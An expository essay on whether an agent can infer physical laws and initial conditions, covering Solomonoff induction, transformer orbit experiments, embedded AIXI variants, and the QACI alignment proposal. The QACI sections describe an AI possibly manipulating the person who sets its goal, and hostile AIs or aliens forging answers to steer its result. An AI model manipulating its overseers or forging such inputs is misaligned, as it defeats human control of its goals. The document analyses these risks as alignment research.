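The white noise field that BORG infers also describes the earlier fluctuations at the end of inflation, if inflation happened. This is because the differences in density were still small when the universe was a thousandth of its present size, and small differences evolve in a simple way that physicists can calculate.

Going back further is much harder. Sixty e-folds of inflation multiply every volume by about $10^{78}$, so any particles from before would be almost impossible to find. Inflation would also have stretched any earlier irregularities. If it lasted much longer than 60 e-folds, they would now be far wider than the visible universe, and our part of space would look smooth whatever it was like before. The fluctuations that became galaxies would have arisen only during inflation.

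If the Schrödinger equation always holds, inflation did not destroy the earlier information, but most of it may now be inaccessible. Some could still be accessible if inflation lasted only just long enough. The best place to look would be the widest patterns in the microwave background, but there are very few of these in the sky. Galaxy reconstructions don't yet help, because the widest patterns in Manticore-Deep come from the prior.

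Wolfram suggested that a simple start might have left our phase of the universe with complicated effective initial conditions, and inflation could explain how. The 3 million bits for our neighbourhood are equally compatible with a beginning as simple as the Bunch-Davies vacuum and with an extremely complicated state before inflation, most of which no galaxy survey could ever detect.

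## Inferring the laws from data by universal induction

The Manticore reconstructions take the laws as given and infer an early density field. An agent that doesn't know the laws has to infer them too. Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for this, and if a short law generates the data, a theorem limits the method's total error.

### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose an agent receives a stream of bits, and a computable law $\mu$ gives the probability that each new bit is 1. The agent predicts using the universal prior $M$. Solomonoff proved that

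$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the law. The left side adds up the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the true ones over an endless series of predictions, averaged over the streams that $\mu$ could produce.

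The bound holds because $\mu$ is one of the agent's hypotheses, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. So $M$ assigns any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. An agent that encoded the data using $M$ would therefore need at most $K(\mu)$ more bits than one that knew the law, however long the stream. If the agent's probability for a single bit is $q$ and the true one is $p$, the expected number of extra bits needed to encode it is at least $2(p-q)^2/\ln 2$. Adding these up over the whole stream and rearranging gives the bound.

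For a law of 1,000 bits, the right side is $0.3466 \times 1{,}000$, or about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 uses up 0.01 of this total, so the agent should expect to make at most about 34,700 errors of that size. If the law is deterministic, the agent makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, because each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the weight $M$ assigns to the data at least halves, and that weight can't fall below $2^{-1000}$.

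By this standard, short laws need very little data. Even a 30,000-bit law would allow at most 30,000 wrong guesses, and a compressed webcam video carries that many bits in a few hundredths of a second. However, $\mu$ is the law of the agent's own data, so its length has to cover physics, the initial state (or at least its statistics), the agent's location, and how the agent's camera turns light into bits.

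### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. In the Rule 30 universe with a second black cell $10^{100}$ places away, an agent can predict perfectly for $10^{100}$ steps and then start making mistakes.

It also doesn't count computing time. There are about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually produce more output. Even the right program might take longer to run than the universe has existed.

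Noise makes laws harder to tell apart. Suppose one law gives each bit an even chance of being 1, and another gives it a 51 percent chance. If the second law is true, each observed bit provides on average only about 0.0003 bits of evidence for it. If its program is also 20 bits longer than the first law's, the agent needs about 69,000 observations before the two laws are equally probable. This is consistent with the bound, because the bound is on the sum of squared errors, and an error of 0.01 repeated 69,000 times adds only about 7 to that sum.

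The bound also does not guarantee that the agent has found the true program, since it holds equally for any program that gives the same probabilities for everything the agent will ever see.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a story to argue that people greatly underestimate how much an intelligent agent could infer from a little data. In the story, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, in a pattern that encodes a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Humanity, whose average IQ is 140, spends ten years studying it before a second grid arrives. Physicists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth grid they can predict roughly what the next will look like.

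He then claimed that in our own universe, a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity and be directly considering it by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics." He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what can be inferred from data. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. But he thinks human scientists have come nowhere near this limit. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains over seven million bits, which would be more than enough to single out a 30,000-bit law if every bit helped.

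A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that hardly any of them would help. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The reply gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but only with a delicate apparatus that he shielded from moving air.

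Many theories fit the video as well as Newton's does. The ground might push or pull everything with a constant acceleration, objects might fall by nature, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than the apple, centred millions of metres below the picture. Even if the agent guessed that the object existed, it couldn't tell whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance or the cube, because the force hardly changes during a fall of one metre. The two pictures titotal used to illustrate the argument were computer graphics, so neither universal gravitation nor general relativity had produced them.

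The case against inferring general relativity from the frames is stronger still. The theory changes Newton's predicted path for an apple falling one metre by at most about a nanometre, while a webcam pixel covers roughly a millimetre. The frames therefore give almost no evidence for it over Newton's theory, and more frames of the same kind wouldn't help. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to tell the two theories apart.

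However, titotal argues against the claim that the agent would rank Newton's theory near the top and give general relativity a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky made only the weaker claim that the agent would be considering general relativity. This is trivially true in Solomonoff induction, since the agent considers every computable hypothesis before it sees any data. The claim is interesting only if the agent gives general relativity more than a negligible probability, which depends on how many more bits the theory takes to describe than its rivals.

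One of the rivals also helps Yudkowsky's case. Einstein started from the idea that gravity feels the same as being in an accelerating spaceship, and an agent that noticed that all objects fall at the same rate might have the same idea. But the agent would still be far from his equations for how matter curves spacetime.

A frame contains more information than the apple's path. Yudkowsky imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that simulates every simple universe and looks for ones containing its data. If few simple universes contain apples, grass and webcams, and most of those that do have laws like ours, the agent could learn a lot from the picture's existence alone. But a program for a small animated scene would also produce the picture, without simulating billions of years of evolution and then locating one camera. The reply refutes the idea that the apple's motion reveals general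 relativity, but it doesn't settle what an ideal inductor would conclude from the whole picture, because nobody knows which kind of program has more weight.

### Models trained on orbits

Researchers can't run Solomonoff induction, but they can train a neural network to predict data from a known law and then check whether it has learned the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

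The team then trained the same model further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. It predicted the forces poorly, though a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance. The team also used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the model's outputs for five samples of solar systems. The program found a different wrong formula each time, and three of the five didn't include distance. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

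Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They found something similar with Othello. A model trained to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still allowed the correct set of legal moves, so it had kept roughly the information it needed for predicting.

Two follow-ups in February 2026 explain the orbit result differently. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged, and looked for a fixed weighted sum of its internal activity that gave the force. On 50 new test sets, this sum correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model. The data for the extra training contained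 only one value for the star's mass, so the model could do well on them while losing information about quantities such as distance and speed.

This shows that the original model contained information about the force, but not that it had Newton's law. The recovered forces were wrong by about 25 percent on average, and the formula fitted to them had an inverse-square term plus a leftover term. Vafa and colleagues had also warned that finding a quantity inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Both findings could be right if the model contained approximate information about the force but didn't use it when learning a new task.

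Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the original experiment's failure to how it represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the model learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model was given.

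| Past positions visible | Fit to Newton's force ($R^2$) | Fit to the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Here an $R^2$ of 1 means that a weighted sum of the model's internal activity gives the quantity exactly. When given a hundred positions, the model represented the orbit as Kepler did, by the ellipse the planet follows. It represented the force when given only two, because two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law but make an ellipse harder to fit.

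The model with the longer memory predicted better because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. An agent that cared only about predicting these orbits would therefore have had no reason to prefer Newton's law. Newton's law has an advantage when the data also include falling apples, tides and comets, because one short law then replaces many separate patterns. Solomonoff induction would favour it for that reason, but training a network on a single kind of data would not.

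Liu and colleagues also had to know what to look for. They chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Other researchers now test whether language models can find a law they haven't been told. To keep the models from relying on physics they have memorized, these tests often change the laws, for example by replacing the square of the distance in Newton's law with the power 1.5. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent gets a fixed number of rounds to experiment on a simulated world, and must then explain its physics and write a program for it. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places models in a room with three balls where one physical law may differ from ours. Letting the agent choose its experiments addresses one of titotal's complaints, that a webcam can't isolate one cause from another.

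In September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reported that language models could find some laws, but not reliably. The models often proposed better laws than the ones they finally chose. Solomonoff induction has an exact rule for choosing, which weighs each law's fit to the data against its length, but real agents have to estimate both.

### An inductor outside its own hypotheses

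Solomonoff's bound on prediction error assumes that a computable law generates the data. That assumption fails if the world contains the inductor, which is uncomputable. The bound then guarantees nothing, though the inductor might still predict well.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also has the problem of dualism. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. Critics imagine it dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It could predict that its camera would break, but it would still plan as though it could keep acting afterwards.

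The most obvious repair is to let the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both.

They prove that this can fail even in a simple world that just repeats each action back to the agent. For some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy of its action. This happens because joint AIXI gives more weight to programs that predicted its past actions, and some sequences can keep favouring programs that are wrong about the percepts. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't weight programs by how well they predict its actions.

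The action sequence has to be uncomputable and chosen to cause trouble, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial repair. Some programs stop producing output, so the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether something similar holds for worlds with randomness. Rescaling also doesn't add the agent's own behaviour to its hypotheses.

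### Agents that predict themselves

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues addressed that remaining problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025). Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the true universe has any positive prior probability, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities.

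This condition is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its list of hypotheses. Adding a universe that contains the agent changes the agent's predictions and therefore its behaviour, so the new universe no longer contains the same agent. The list must already include the agents that use it.

Earlier researchers solved a version of this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half and then doing the opposite of the answer, a trick Wolpert's proof also used. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

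Meulemans and colleagues show that their embedded agents can use this device, and construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It is a weighted mixture of all programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. They prove that a consistent mixture exists. Several such agents can share a universe and learn to predict themselves and one another.

| Agent | What its hypotheses generate | Can they include a world with such an agent in it? | What remains unsolved |
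|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, given its actions | No | Treats itself as outside the world |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts | No | Some action sequences prevent learning |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Percepts, given its actions | Yes | Needs unlimited computing |
| Agent with a reflective universal inductor | Actions and percepts | Yes | Needs unlimited computing and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead |

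An agent that predicts itself can also learn about the world from its own behaviour. If it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The universal prior supports such reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

None of this helps the agent identify the universe beyond its own history, because the convergence theorem covers only the agent's future actions and percepts.

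These agents also can't be built. According to Wyeth and Hutter, a computer could approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but there is no limit on how long this might take. A real agent, by contrast, is an ordinary physical computer, so a world that contains it may well be computable. The true program may then be on Solomonoff's list, but the agent can't work through the list.

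In a discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, an essay on agents smaller than their world, one reader argued that ideal theories of this kind can't guide real agents, because they require an agent to search every practical strategy and follow the best, and that search isn't practical. The reader added that a strong chess player doesn't approximate the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their moves by past performance", even if the resulting moves are similar. Another reader replied that chess programs can't search every possible line of play either, yet they do well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest.

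The reply shows that an impossible ideal can suggest a good method, but it doesn't show that Solomonoff induction does so for finding laws. In the orbit experiments, how the researchers represented space and how many past positions the model could use mattered most, and Solomonoff's bound doesn't help in choosing either.

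## QACI, an AI alignment proposal that assumes a simple universe

Solomonoff induction is an impossible calculation that serves as an ideal for prediction. In October 2022 Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which uses another impossible calculation to define an AI's goal. The AI would look for the action that scores highest on a mathematical expression. The score depends on what one person would have written on one computer if a file there had contained different text. The expression covers every universe that a computer could run from a simple beginning, and it identifies the person by particular strings of data, without mentioning the person, the computer or the Earth.

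### The question and the answer

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large random file, which serves as the question, and a person opens it. The file is noise, so the person has nothing to answer. If it had contained the request "return a good scoring of actions", the person would have thought about it for perhaps a week and saved an answer. QACI uses that hypothetical answer to define the AI's goal. The week ends before the AI starts running, so the AI can't manipulate the person into giving it an easier goal.

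A week is too short to work out what a powerful AI should do, so the person can use their answer to pose a new question for another hypothetical week and pass on notes. They could set up a large network of such weeks, with enough repetition that the network still works if something goes wrong in one, such as a truck hitting them. The network finally produces a formula that scores every available action from 0 to 1. The AI outputs one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI.

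### Universes on a tape

Leake and Persson published the full definition of QACI in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* in 2023, when both worked at Orthogonal, an AI alignment group. All the universes in the definition run on a universal quantum Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The quantum version can be in a superposition of many tapes. A world-state consists of one particular tape, the position of the machine's head, and the machine's internal state.

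Each universe starts from a tape with a finite number of 1s. If $N$ is the tape's contents read as a binary number, the universe's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}$$

A tape of $\ell$ bits is a number around $2^\ell$, so its weight is about $2^{-2\ell}$. Each extra bit divides the weight by four, compared with two under the universal prior.

The tape has to contain both the laws and the initial state, so QACI relies here on both being short. If they take 30,000 bits together, our universe has a weight of about $2^{-60{,}000}$. If the tape had to specify an exact microstate of the early universe, which would take $10^{88}$ bits, the weight would be $2^{-2 \times 10^{88}}$.

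QACI might still work if the true initial state was that long. By Chen and Tumulka's theorem, a typical complicated state gives any observation almost the same probability as a simple even mixture does. A simple universe would therefore have branches that contain the same person, computer and file, and the expression could take its answer from there. In Leake's explanation, which is a dialogue, one character objects that a computer can only approximate a universe made of real numbers. Another replies that he might be in the approximation and couldn't tell. So QACI needs only some short initial state that could have led to our surroundings, even if the true one is long.

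The machine then runs each universe forward, and step $n$ gets a weight proportional to $1/(n+1)^2$. If it takes one step for each of the $10^{246}$ Planck-sized cells of space and time, the present has a weight of about $10^{-492}$. If the weight halved at every step instead, the present's weight would be $2^{-10^{246}}$. Leake chose a quantum machine for a similar reason, since an ordinary computer probably needs exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. One reader found the choice of $1/n^2$ arbitrary, and Leake partly concedes this in a dialogue, writing that "at some point you just have to pick something."

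### Finding one file in a universe

The expression has to find the question file and two other large strings, which Leake and Persson call observations. These might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code, a language model and an explanation of QACI. People would produce one observation before the question and the other after it, and the expression counts only matches in which the second comes after the question.

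For example, suppose the world-state is a row of eight cells, 01101001, and the search is for the string 101. A program $f$ splits the row into the string, found in cells three to five, and the remaining cells. A second program $g$ puts another string in the same place, so inserting 011 gives 01011001. For every possible replacement, $f$ must recover the string that $g$ inserted.

This rule excludes a program that prints 101 without reading the row, but it allows one that reads the last three cells, 001, flips the first and reports 101, since $g$ could flip it back. A program can make any data look like any string of the same length this way, but the list of cells to flip is part of the program. For a random one-gigabyte file, that list takes about eight billion bits.

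A program that locates the file only has to specify where it is and how to read a computer's memory from the underlying physics. The search works only if this takes far fewer bits than the file contains, so our location must have a short description. An address for one Planck-sized cell takes 817 bits, and the different searches can share the instructions for reading memory. Leake suggests files of several gigabytes, which should leave a wide margin.

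In simplified notation, the weight of a match is

$$S(f,g)\;\times\;\delta(\omega)\;\times\;\frac{\text{SimilarPasts}(\omega,\omega')}{R(f)+R(g)}$$

averaged over all replacement strings. $S$ measures the simplicity of the two programs and, in the suggested definition, falls by a factor of four per bit. $\delta(\omega)$ is the weight of the world-state $\omega$ within its universe, and $R$ is running time. SimilarPasts measures how much history $\omega$ shares with the altered world-state $\omega'$, which favours replacements that change the file and leave the rest of the world alone. If quantum randomness produced the file, a branch with nearly the same past and a different file already exists.

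To get the answer, the expression replaces the random file with the real question and searches the futures of the altered world-state. A genuine answer must carry a signature of $2^{31}$ bits (about 270 megabytes), calculated from the answer and the question. People must be able to calculate signatures, but doing so must take more computation than the AI and the search programs can perform, because otherwise they could forge answers.

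### Guessing instead of computing

Nobody could evaluate this expression. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, is described in its own text as "highly uncomputable". Leake answers that the AI only has to make good guesses about the result. The dialogue considers worlds that start simply and eventually lead to the room where three characters are talking, and asks whether one of them, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Taken literally, the question requires computing the whole history of the universe, but anyone who knows Shinji can answer it at once. A smarter AI should guess at least as well, and it could also ask people.

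QACI therefore needs only a weak form of the claim that an agent inside the universe can infer its laws and initial state. The AI has to work out which universes have the most weight and learn enough about the people in them to predict their answers, but it doesn't have to identify the initial state.

The Shinji example supports the second of these tasks much better than the first. Everyone in the dialogue takes for granted which world the question is about, but the AI has to compare the total weights of worlds, and no experience would correct a mistake. Solomonoff's bound offers little reassurance because it covers a long series of predictions, while the AI makes a single guess from fixed data. Leake separates the problem of finding an expression that points to the right world from that of building an AI that guesses well. This division is reasonable, but a better guesser would make a flawed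 expression more dangerous because it would be more likely to find the unintended answer.

One reader also objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all. The reader preferred a system that starts working at modest ability and improves gradually.

### How close the physics has to be

Leake lists it as an unsolved problem how precisely the prior has to capture our world, and has little confidence in the details of the physical part of the definition. An exact match may be unnecessary, because if the machine simulated a universe with slightly wrong constants of nature, some branches could still contain the same Wikipedia and the same computer. Leake suggests running a universe for one step with numbers of one binary digit, then for two steps with two digits, and so on, so that any finite stretch of history eventually becomes indistinguishable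 from the exact version. But even if the strings match, the person in an approximate universe might not give the same answer.

The choice of machine is another problem. *A rough sketch* warns that details of how Turing machines encode programs could dominate the result. If the encoding favors a wrong world, no later data could correct this, because the strings are fixed.

### The weight of a single branch

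The quantum machine avoids an exponential number of steps, but it doesn't avoid the cost of branches. A world-state is the whole tape in one branch, and its weight includes the squared amplitude of that branch. Angélica's billion coin tosses alone would divide the weight of each resulting world-state by $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. If nearly all the detail in Hartle's estimate of the visible universe came from branching, the present world-state would have by far its largest penalty from that source:

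| Source of the penalty | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| A 30,000-bit program for the laws and initial state | $2^{-60{,}000}$ |
| Reaching step $10^{246}$ | $2^{-1{,}630}$ |
| An 817-bit address | $2^{-1{,}630}$ |
| Disguising other data as a one-gigabyte file | $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{10}}$ |
| One exact branch of the visible universe | $2^{-6 \times 10^{90}}$ |

Leake and Persson wanted their definition to give our world-state a "hopefully non-exponentially-small" weight. As written, it doesn't seem to do this for a universe that branches as much as ours.

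The problem is serious because much smaller universes can contain the same strings. A universe whose starting tape holds ten gigabytes of the required data and almost nothing else has a weight of about $2^{-1.6 \times 10^{11}}$, vastly more than our branch. It contains no person, but disguising programs can find any signed answer in it, though only with tiny weight. After locating the question, the expression rescales the answers' weights to add up to one, so the tiny weight of these meaningless answers would no longer limit their influence, and they would overwhelm the real one.

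Adding up all the branches that contain the file might fix this, since most of them differ only in irrelevant details. But the definition keeps only the world-states with the highest weight, to favour the earliest match and exclude later impostors. A repair would have to combine branches while still excluding the impostors.

### Accidental matches and forgeries

Leake distinguishes accidental mismatches from hostile ones. An accidental mismatch gives a garbled answer, and Leake hopes that many such answers will cancel out when the expression averages them. That works only if the correct matches have a reasonable share of the weight.

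Hostile mismatches are harder to prevent. An alien superintelligence, or an AI launched later on Earth, could fill its surroundings with fake questions and answers to control QACI's result. The signatures and the preference for early matches are meant to prevent this. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule intended to resist threats. Another danger is that the person might launch an unaligned AI during one of the hypothetical weeks.

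Leake is particularly worried that aliens could use quantum randomness to produce every possible string, each in some branch. They would match a given random gigabyte file in only one branch in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. But if the original file came from quantum coin tosses, the real computer also produced it in only that fraction of its branches, so the file's randomness gives the real world no advantage over the forgers. The observations should give it more of an advantage, because a planet with people is much more likely than coin tosses to produce Wikipedia. Aliens could reduce that advantage by simulating civilizations like ours. Leake has asked for someone who understands physics better to work out whether such forgeries could succeed.

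### Modelling a person instead of a universe

Christiano, who helped develop UDASSA, had earlier proposed defining an AI's goal through a hypothetical person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) takes a mathematical model of one human brain, places it in an imaginary environment with a very powerful computer, and lets it deliberate. The AI's goal is whatever this process finally returns. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to state but very hard to calculate. It also objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be wrong in some respects.

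Christiano's plan needs data about a person, but doesn't require the universe to have a short description. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) warned that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the simplest specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be that description. A search for the simplest model of the brain would then return a program that runs the universe and finds the person in it. Christiano considered this a hazard, but QACI is designed to do it. In a branching universe, such a program would also have to specify the person's branch, so a direct model of the brain might be shorter.

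Both plans are vulnerable to simulators. Christiano noted that someone with far greater resources could simulate the experiment that supplies the data and change its results. He did not consider his 2012 proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

### Looking for an agent instead of a file

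Leake took the idea of searching whole universes from Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a proposal by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In PreDCA, the AI considers hypotheses about the universe and looks in each for its own precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It then works out which precursors are human, infers what they want, and helps them get it. The AI discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that looks like a hostile simulator.

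PreDCA depends on the theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel. The theory's main tool, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis about physics and determines which computations the universe carries out. The AI can then find itself by looking for its own program, so it doesn't need gigabytes of identifying data. But it has to recognise agents and their desires, which are much harder to define than strings. Leake prefers strings because information theory can offer guarantees about them.

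*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also reports a serious objection to the theory, that its monotonicity principle seems to contradict human preferences. Under this principle, running an additional computation can never make the world worse, so an agent could not object to a simulation of someone suffering. Every solution known to Kosoy requires accepting some strange philosophical claim.

### Present status

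In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, May 2023), Leake, who writes online as carado, called QACI the group's best candidate for a formal goal. QACI remains a mathematical sketch with important parts missing. Leake and Persson list requirements for the signature function but don't supply one, and they haven't settled how to combine the scores from different answers. They also leave open how to build an AI that would faithfully pursue such a goal, work that Leake considers too dangerous to publish.

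Kosoy now works on an approach called computational superimitation. She hopes to eventually build a superintelligence based on it, but wants the theory to be much more advanced first.
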